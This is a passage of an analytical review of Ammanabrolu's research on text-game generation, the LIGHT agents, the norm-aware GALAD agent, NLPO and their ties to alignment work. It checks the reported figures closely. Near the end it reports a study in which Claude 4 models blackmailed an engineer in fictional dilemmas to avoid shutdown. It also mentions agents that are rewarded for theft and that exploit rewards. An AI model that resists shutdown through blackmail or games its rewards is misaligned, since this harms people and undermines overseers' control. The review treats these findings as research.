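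The simpler generator is a Markov chain, which picks each item according to probabilities that depend on earlier choices. It uses a graph of 1,703 ingredients from more than 20,000 online recipes, in which the weight of a link is the number of recipes that use both ingredients. For example, eggs and white sugar appear together in 3,774 recipes, and hot milk and orange juice in one.

The generator starts with a random ingredient, favouring common ones, and adds others that often appear with those it has chosen. It multiplies each candidate's weight by the square of the number of chosen ingredients that the candidate has ever appeared with. If the list has three ingredients, a candidate that has appeared with all three gets a factor of nine, and a candidate that has appeared with only one gets a factor of one. This allows new combinations while making fish in a cookie recipe unlikely.

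An action graph then turns the list into steps. To cut a carrot, for example, the player first has to find the carrot and a knife. An object graph sets their locations, such as putting the carrot in the refrigerator. The other generator replaces the Markov chain with two language models. One produces the ingredients, and the other, GPT-2 fine-tuned on recipes, writes the instructions. This generator doesn't need the action graph because GPT-2 learns the order of steps from real recipes.

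Ammanabrolu and colleagues compared five designs: a game made by a person, a random game, two Markov-chain games, one with four ingredients and one with eight, and a language-model game. Each came in a one-room and a five-room version. Seventy-five people each played one game of each size and rated both on seven-point scales, so each game had about 15 players.

Players found the random games least coherent. They rated the generated games about as highly as the human-made ones. The language model's games scored higher than the Markov chains' games on coherence and sense of accomplishment, but slightly lower on originality. Larger houses made the quests more surprising but less coherent.

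These ratings don't establish that the generators matched a skilled designer. The person who made the human version wasn't required to have game-design experience, and a lack of clear differences in ratings from 15 players is weak evidence of equality. The pairwise results also appear to conflict with the text. If the signs mean the same thing throughout the table, players found the random one-room game more original than the human-made one, but the text reports the reverse.

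Ammanabrolu's story-generation papers from these years deal with the same problem of making one event lead sensibly to another. *Automated Storytelling via Causal, Commonsense Plot Ordering* (Ammanabrolu, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) presents C2PO, a system that takes key events from an existing plot and fills the gaps using a model of everyday knowledge. It works forward from one event by inferring what the character would want next, and backward from the following event by inferring what the character would have needed first. It then looks for the best link between the two chains. In comparisons, 351 people judged C2PO's stories more plausibly ordered and better overall than those of two other systems, for both mysteries and fairy tales. They did not find them significantly more enjoyable than those of the rival designed for storytelling. Like the quest generator, C2PO uses a graph to restrict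 what can come next, but its links are expectations rather than strict requirements. In one story, for example, Holmes notices a pair of trouser knees and takes a shower before continuing the investigation.

### Whether creation is a better test of understanding

Ammanabrolu and Riedl argued in their 2021 roadmap that making a coherent world tests understanding better than solving one does. The mistakes in these generated worlds support part of that argument. An agent can score well in Zork without knowing what a vault is, because the game's author has already given the vault a sensible size. A generator has to set the size itself, and a reader can see at once when it is wrong. The games with random links had the same characters, places and objects as AskBERT's, yet three quarters of the fairy-tale players found them less coherent, so AskBERT had recovered some sensible relations from the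 story.

A coherent result can also come from knowledge that people put into the system. In the cooking games, Ammanabrolu and colleagues built the object graph by hand, so placing carrots in the refrigerator is not evidence of what the generator understood. Ratings can mislead too. Most mystery players found the game built from rules and templates more interesting than AskBERT's, but that game's author had written the templates in advance.

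None of these studies had the same system both solve a game and create a world, then checked which result better predicted its performance on new problems. Creation is a good way to find gaps in common sense, but the claim that it measures understanding better than solving games does remains untested. Less subjective measures would help, and the work in LIGHT provides two: whether a generated quest can be finished and whether an agent learns anything useful from it.

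### Acting and persuading in LIGHT

LIGHT, the crowdsourced fantasy world, has 663 locations, 3,462 objects and 1,775 characters, but its characters originally had no goals. *How to Motivate Your Dragon* (Ammanabrolu, Urbanek and colleagues, 2020) added 7,486 quests and 2,111 recordings of people playing them.

In one quest, a dragon wants to recover a stolen egg and punish the knight who took it. The crowdworker who wrote the quest listed the actions that would lead to this goal and follow from it, including taking the egg, hitting the knight and returning to the mountains. Players mostly talked, and the average recording has about eleven lines of dialogue and two actions.

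The agent can reach a goal, such as getting a sword, by acting or by persuading its partner to act, and the game engine gives a reward of 1 either way. A separate model, called the Dungeon Master, rewards dialogue that fits the character and situation, so a "speech goal" measures how natural the agent sounds rather than whether it persuades anyone. In a recording with n lines, the agent earns 1/(2n) for saying one of those lines and another 1/(2n) when the Dungeon Master ranks its line among the most likely.

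One network chooses actions and another chooses dialogue, both from lists taken from the human recordings. A switch lets the agent act after a fixed number of lines of dialogue. The agent's partner is a pretrained model that doesn't change during training, so the agent and partner can't develop a private language.

Ammanabrolu and colleagues tested the agent on 211 quests that it had not trained on. They varied its pretraining and compared reinforcement learning with imitation of the human recordings. The table gives success rates in percent:

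| Pretraining | Action goal, reinforcement learning | Speech goal, reinforcement learning | Both goals, reinforcement learning | Both goals, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 11.8 | 10.3 | 0.03 |
| Reddit and common sense | 14.6 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| LIGHT | 11.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 9.3 |
| All of these together | 25.1 | 9.4 | 8.1 | 11.5 |
| Reddit and common sense first, then all | 42.0 | 33.0 | 30.3 | 14.7 |

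People reached the action goal in 60% of their games. The best agent achieved both goals about twice as often with reinforcement learning as with imitation, which supports the dissertation's case for interaction. Ammanabrolu and colleagues write that reinforcement learning was better for every type of pretraining, but in their own results imitation was ahead for the agents pretrained on LIGHT alone or on everything together. The benefit of interaction depended heavily on what the agent had learned beforehand, and reinforcement learning did worse with most kinds of pretraining than with none.

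When the best agent could only talk, it persuaded its partner to complete the goal in only 4% of quests. Removing the reward for natural dialogue raised this to 6.7%, but the agent's success at its own speech goal fell from 34.1% to 9.5% of quests. An agent that could only act reached its goal in 46.9% of quests, more often than one that also had to talk.

### Training on generated quests

*Situated Dialogue Learning through Procedural Environment Generation* (Ammanabrolu, Jia and Riedl, 2021) used generated worlds to train agents for LIGHT. This combined playing and creating, which the dissertation's abstract only promised to propose. The paper appeared online in October 2021, three months after the defence, and at a conference in 2022.

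LIGHT's original quests mostly involve getting an object or hitting or hugging someone. Ammanabrolu and colleagues generated more quests of the rarer types and introduced them gradually, to keep agents from memorising the few original examples.

The generator picks a character and finds a suitable location. A language model writes a motivation and then the actions that would satisfy it. Other models add a second character, four neighbouring locations and the objects the quest is likely to need. The agent could complete 89% of the resulting quests. In the rest, the generated world did not fit the goal.

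The first verb of a quest's motivation defines its type. Ammanabrolu and colleagues generated three pools of quests, in which the most common type had at most 64, 16 and 2 more examples than the rarest. In the full curriculum, the agent trained on an unbalanced pool and then on each of these in turn. It got the same total amount of practice as agents that trained on a single pool.

They compared this curriculum with two others. One repeated the rare quests from the original data, which balanced the types without adding new situations. The other assembled worlds at random, so a desert might lie next to a swamp. The tests used 211 human-recorded quests that the agents had not seen, and the table gives success rates in percent:

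| Training quests | Both goals, no pretraining | Both goals, best pretraining | Action goal, best pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.3 | 30.3 | 42.0 |
| Repeated rare quests, in stages | 13.8 | 34.4 | 47.3 |
| Random worlds, in stages | 1.7 | 20.7 | 33.5 |
| Generated quests, in stages | 15.5 | 37.3 | 50.6 |

Generated quests gave the best results, but more than half of the improvement came from repeating old ones. For the pretrained agent, success on both goals rose by 4.1 points with repeated quests and by another 2.9 with generated ones. Adding random worlds gave worse results than adding none, even though they were the most varied, so variety helped only when the worlds made sense. This result is stronger evidence that coherence matters than players' ratings are, though the random worlds also resembled the test quests least.

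Training in stages mattered less for the pretrained agent than the paper's conclusions suggest. Ammanabrolu and colleagues report that balancing the types brings no significant gain unless the agent trains on the pools in sequence. This fits the results for the agent without pretraining, which reached 11.2% with the n = 16 pool alone and 15.5% with the full curriculum. But the pretrained agent reached 35.9% with that pool alone, so most of its improvement did not depend on the stages.

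## From text games to aligning language agents

The dissertation's abstract, printed in Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Prithviraj Ammanabrolu* (2021), is about agents that reach goals, whatever those goals are, and doesn't mention values or alignment. In 2022, after moving to the Allen Institute for AI, Ammanabrolu began publishing papers on making agents follow human norms and preferences, so any link to the dissertation has to be shown from those papers.

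### GALAD and games that reward burglary

Early in Zork, the player breaks into a white house that belongs to someone else and takes what is inside. The game awards points for reaching the kitchen, so an agent that learns only from points learns to break in.

*Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) presents GALAD, an agent meant to play well while doing less harm to itself and others. The tests used Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 human-written games that Dan Hendrycks and others released in 2021. Annotators labelled actions in the games' source code as good or bad, for the player or for others, with a severity from 1 to 3. Killing a person is a 3, theft a 2 and trespassing a 1. The labels don't depend on circumstances, so breaking into a house is always labelled bad.

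GALAD gets its norms from Delphi, an 11-billion-parameter language model trained on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, such as that killing a bear is wrong. Consulting a model of that size at every move would be too slow. Ammanabrolu and colleagues instead used Delphi beforehand to grade example commands from other games, and then trained a much smaller model, GPT-2, to suggest commands. Its loss on each example was

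L = λ(1 − P(bad | c, a)) · L_seq,

where c is the recent text of the game, a is the command, P is Delphi's probability that the command is bad, L_seq is the ordinary loss for predicting the command, and λ is a constant. If Delphi gives a theft a 90% chance of being bad, that example counts a tenth as much as a harmless one. The small model therefore gets little practice at suggesting thefts.

In a new game, this model suggests 40 commands at each step, and a second network learns from the game's points which to choose. The second network follows DRRN, the agent that Yao and colleagues had tested with hashed text. GALAD also draws on Ammanabrolu's earlier work. Some of the example commands came from JerichoWorld, and the test games came from Jericho, which Ammanabrolu had helped to create. Like KG-A2C, GALAD narrows the choice of commands before learning which ones earn points. But it has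 no knowledge graph, the tool that the dissertation's abstract puts at the centre of its approach.

### What the 25% reduction measures

The main rivals use policy shaping, in which a separate model judges each command during play and the agent lowers its estimate of any command judged immoral. The table gives averages over the 25 games:

| Agent | Harm score | Completion (% of points) | Harm divided by completion |
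|---|---|---|---|
| CALM, no norms | 2.35 | 3.48 | 0.68 |
| CMPS, policy shaping | 1.48 | 3.39 | 0.44 |
| CMPS+, policy shaping with GALAD's example commands | 2.16 | 3.62 | 0.60 |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76 | 0.33 |
| GALAD steered by the true labels | 0.45 | 3.52 | 0.13 |

Ammanabrolu and colleagues report that GALAD achieved 4% better task performance and 25% less harmful behaviour than the next best agents. The 4% gain is a rise from 3.62% to just 3.76% of the available points. The 25% figure matches the fall in harm relative to completion, from 0.44 to 0.33, but the harm score itself fell by only 15%. GALAD did less harm than CMPS in only 12 of the 25 games and more in another 12.

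The comparison with CMPS+ is fairer, because that agent learned from the same example commands, and it also favours GALAD more. GALAD's harm score was 42% lower overall and lower in 20 games. Some of that difference may be due to Delphi, which is much larger than the model that judges commands for CMPS+.

When the researchers steered GALAD with the benchmark's own labels, harm fell by a further 64% and completion by only 6%. Most of the remaining harm was therefore avoidable, at least in the small part of each game that these agents reached. Getting further in the games requires more harm. Shi (2025) notes in *Towards Capable and Ethical Text-based Game Agents* that a player of Zork has to steal the lantern to progress. Expert walkthroughs, which avoid needless wrongdoing, still have an average harm score of about 13 on the 15 games that Shi tested.

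Ammanabrolu and colleagues also trained a version to prefer commands that Delphi considered bad. It did more harm than GALAD and completed less (3.49%). They take this as evidence that harm and success do not always go together, though the scoring may contribute, since it counts the player's own death as a harm.

In an appendix, they acknowledge that the trained GALAD still behaved harmfully in more scenarios than beneficially. Some of the beneficial behaviour was trivial. In one example, the agent wanders around a costume ball, dances alone and receives a "good for self" label.

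### Whose norms the agent learns

To check the labels, Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed 210 scenes, each with the 15 preceding moves, to 71 crowdworkers. The workers considered 81% of the scenes morally significant. They agreed with the labels on good or bad 67% of the time. They agreed with the full label, which included who was affected and how severely, only 24% of the time. The researchers therefore left severity out of their main results.

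The workers were 70% white, and 66% described themselves as liberal or moderately liberal. Ammanabrolu and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi's training data, the games and the labels all lean heavily towards Western norms. A low harm score therefore means that an agent did little harm as judged by those norms. The researchers also warn against using such agents to judge what people do in real life.

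Shi argues against using a single fixed standard, because moral judgements vary with culture and context. Shi's agent HuMAL learns from one person's ratings of selected moves. Four people from different cultural backgrounds each trained a copy on Zork I, giving about 1,050 ratings on average. They gave their own agents an average immorality score of 1.07, while the other participants gave the same agents 1.88. All four agents completed nearly the same share of the game.

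This is some evidence that an agent can learn personal values from a manageable number of ratings. But the sample is tiny, and participants who knew which agent was theirs may have rated it generously. A larger experiment on ten games used the benchmark's labels instead of human ratings. Shi reports that HuMAL reduced immorality by 73% compared with CMPS, but the average scores, 1.75 for CMPS and 1.01 for HuMAL, give a reduction of 42%. Unlike CMPS, HuMAL had also trained on the same kind of labels that determined its score.

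### Text generation as a series of moves

Ammanabrolu's other line of work from 2022 applies reinforcement learning to writing rather than to games. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2022) treats writing as a series of actions, each of which adds one token, a word or part of a word. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the reward comes when the text is finished. The state is fully visible, but GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens to choose from at every step, far more than the number of words Zork's parser recognizes.

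Their starting point was PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that limits how much the policy changes in each update. They also subtracted a penalty from the reward:

R̂(s, a) = R(s, a) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, KL measures how far their predictions differ, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the sentiment score of a model trained to continue film reviews positively rose from 0.60 to 0.84, but its writing became much less natural.

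Their own algorithm, NLPO, adds a mask to PPO. It keeps a slightly older copy of the policy, ranks the possible next tokens by that copy's probabilities, and keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.9. If the copy gives "great" a probability of 0.6, "good" 0.25, "fun" 0.1 and "table" 0.05, NLPO keeps the first three and sets the probability of "table" to zero. It refreshes the copy at regular intervals, so the mask reflects what the model has learned about the task.

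Ramamurthy and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks, including summarisation and translation. They named this benchmark GRUE, also the name of the monster in Zork. NLPO generally did better than PPO, especially when the model had first learned from examples. In human evaluations on five tasks, that combination did best overall.

NLPO's advantage over PPO could be very small. On the film reviews, NLPO scored 0.611 for sentiment and PPO 0.602, with equally natural text. When both started from a model that had learned from examples, PPO was slightly ahead, 0.626 to 0.620. The evidence for reinforcement learning in general was stronger. Adding it to training on examples improved automatic scores on six of the seven tasks. On the film reviews, a model trained with a learned reward did better than one trained on five times as many examples.

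The link to text games is explicit in this paper. Ramamurthy and colleagues write that work on eliminating actions inspired NLPO, and they cite KG-A2C as part of that work. They also cite the dissertation itself when they point out that language offers far more actions than most reinforcement-learning algorithms can handle. The three systems restrict different choices in different ways:

| System | What it chooses | What narrows the choice |
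|---|---|---|
| KG-A2C | Words to fill a command template | Objects in the knowledge graph |
| GALAD | A whole command | A language model trained to give bad commands less weight |
| NLPO | The next token | A recent copy of the model in training |

KG-A2C uses facts about the game world to limit the agent's choices, whereas NLPO's mask reflects only what the model recently considered likely. Both methods can rule out something the agent needs. Ramamurthy and colleagues warn that NLPO will remove the wrong tokens if the model starts with no knowledge of the task, which is one reason training on examples first helps.

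*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), which Ammanabrolu co-wrote with Zeqiu Wu and others, changes the reward instead. A single score for a long answer gives a model little information about which part was wrong, so the method scores segments of the answer separately and uses different reward models for different faults, such as false or irrelevant statements. Text-game agents had a similar problem when a long series of commands earned a single reward.

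### The research programme by 2024

By 2024, Ammanabrolu was presenting feedback and world models as two parts of one programme. The abstract of a Stanford talk, *Interactive and Grounded Language Learning* (Ammanabrolu, 2024), opens with nearly the same sentence as the dissertation's abstract, about language as a defining characteristic of human intelligence, and repeats the aim of understanding and generating language "in service of achieving a goal". The talk adds human preference. Feedback from people is supposed to shape how an agent carries out a task, while the agent uses a world model to work out what to do and why.

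UC San Diego's *AI Researcher Raj Ammanabrolu Joins CSE* (2024) describes how an agent can get feedback from people, who tell it how to improve, and from its environment, where it sees the effects of its actions. Ammanabrolu's group also builds neurosymbolic world models, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols. An early example is the Worldformer, which predicts changes to a knowledge graph. Ammanabrolu was also working part-time at the software company Databricks, leading an effort to scale up reinforcement learning from human feedback.

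The 2025 projects described earlier, the TALES benchmark and the guide to multi-turn training, used text games again, but to study how well agents perform tasks rather than norms.

### Where the interest in alignment came from

Ammanabrolu's method carried over into the later papers, where he still treated language as a series of actions and looked for ways to narrow the choice among them. The case that his alignment work grew out of the dissertation is weaker, because most of what made those papers alignment work came from outside the dissertation.

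Liwei Jiang, Yejin Choi and others at the Allen Institute and the University of Washington built Delphi, and several of them co-wrote the GALAD paper. Hendrycks and colleagues had already turned Jericho's games into a test of moral behaviour. Mark Riedl, Ammanabrolu's adviser, had also co-written papers in 2020 and 2021 on teaching agents norms from stories, so people in the Georgia Tech laboratory were working on the subject, though it does not appear in the dissertation's abstract.

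PEARLS Lab's *Pubs*, a list of publications up to 2023, shows the change of colleagues. Riedl co-wrote most of the papers up to 2021. Choi co-wrote none of those, but six of the eight from 2023. The field was also moving towards using reinforcement learning to fit language models to human preferences. Ramamurthy and colleagues cite a series of papers that did this from 2019 onwards, including one by OpenAI researchers that used PPO. Their penalty for straying from the original model also came from that work.

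The dissertation probably influenced how Ammanabrolu approached alignment more than it influenced the decision to work on it. Someone with this background was well placed to see text generation as a problem of too many possible actions. But researchers were already training language models on human feedback, and that work did not depend on text games.

### Whether norms learned in games carry over

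GALAD shows that norms can carry over into games. Delphi learned from statements about everyday life, and its judgements reduced harm in games that GALAD's command model had never seen. Neither the GALAD paper nor Shi tested whether norms learned in a game would affect an agent's behaviour outside it. Shi's other agent, MorAL, alternates between learning the game and learning to avoid immoral commands. It completed 19% more than CMPS with 5% less immorality, but only in games from the same benchmark. Shi leaves web tasks and simulated households to future work.

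The closest evidence comes from much larger models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They mainly blame gaps in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. It worked for chat but did not carry over well when the models used software tools.

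They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in dilemmas much like those in the test. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, it fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, brought it down to about 1%. These conversations also improved behaviour more on a broader audit, even though they were less like the original test.

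GALAD's training resembles the least successful of these methods. Its small model received commands with different weights but no explanation of why any command was wrong. If the same pattern holds for game agents, GALAD's restraint would transfer poorly to a task such as managing someone's email. This is an inference from a very different kind of model. Training an agent in Jiminy Cricket and measuring its behaviour elsewhere would test it directly.

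The fictional setting need not be an obstacle. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on invented stories about AIs that behave well, and this reduced misbehaviour in dilemmas that the stories did not cover. Training on the stories and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories described a character's reasons as well as its actions, whereas a list of game commands gives only the actions.

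The improvements lasted through further reinforcement learning for harmlessness. But Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit rewards in an environment that encourages this. An agent in Zork faces a similar problem, because the game keeps rewarding it for breaking into the house.
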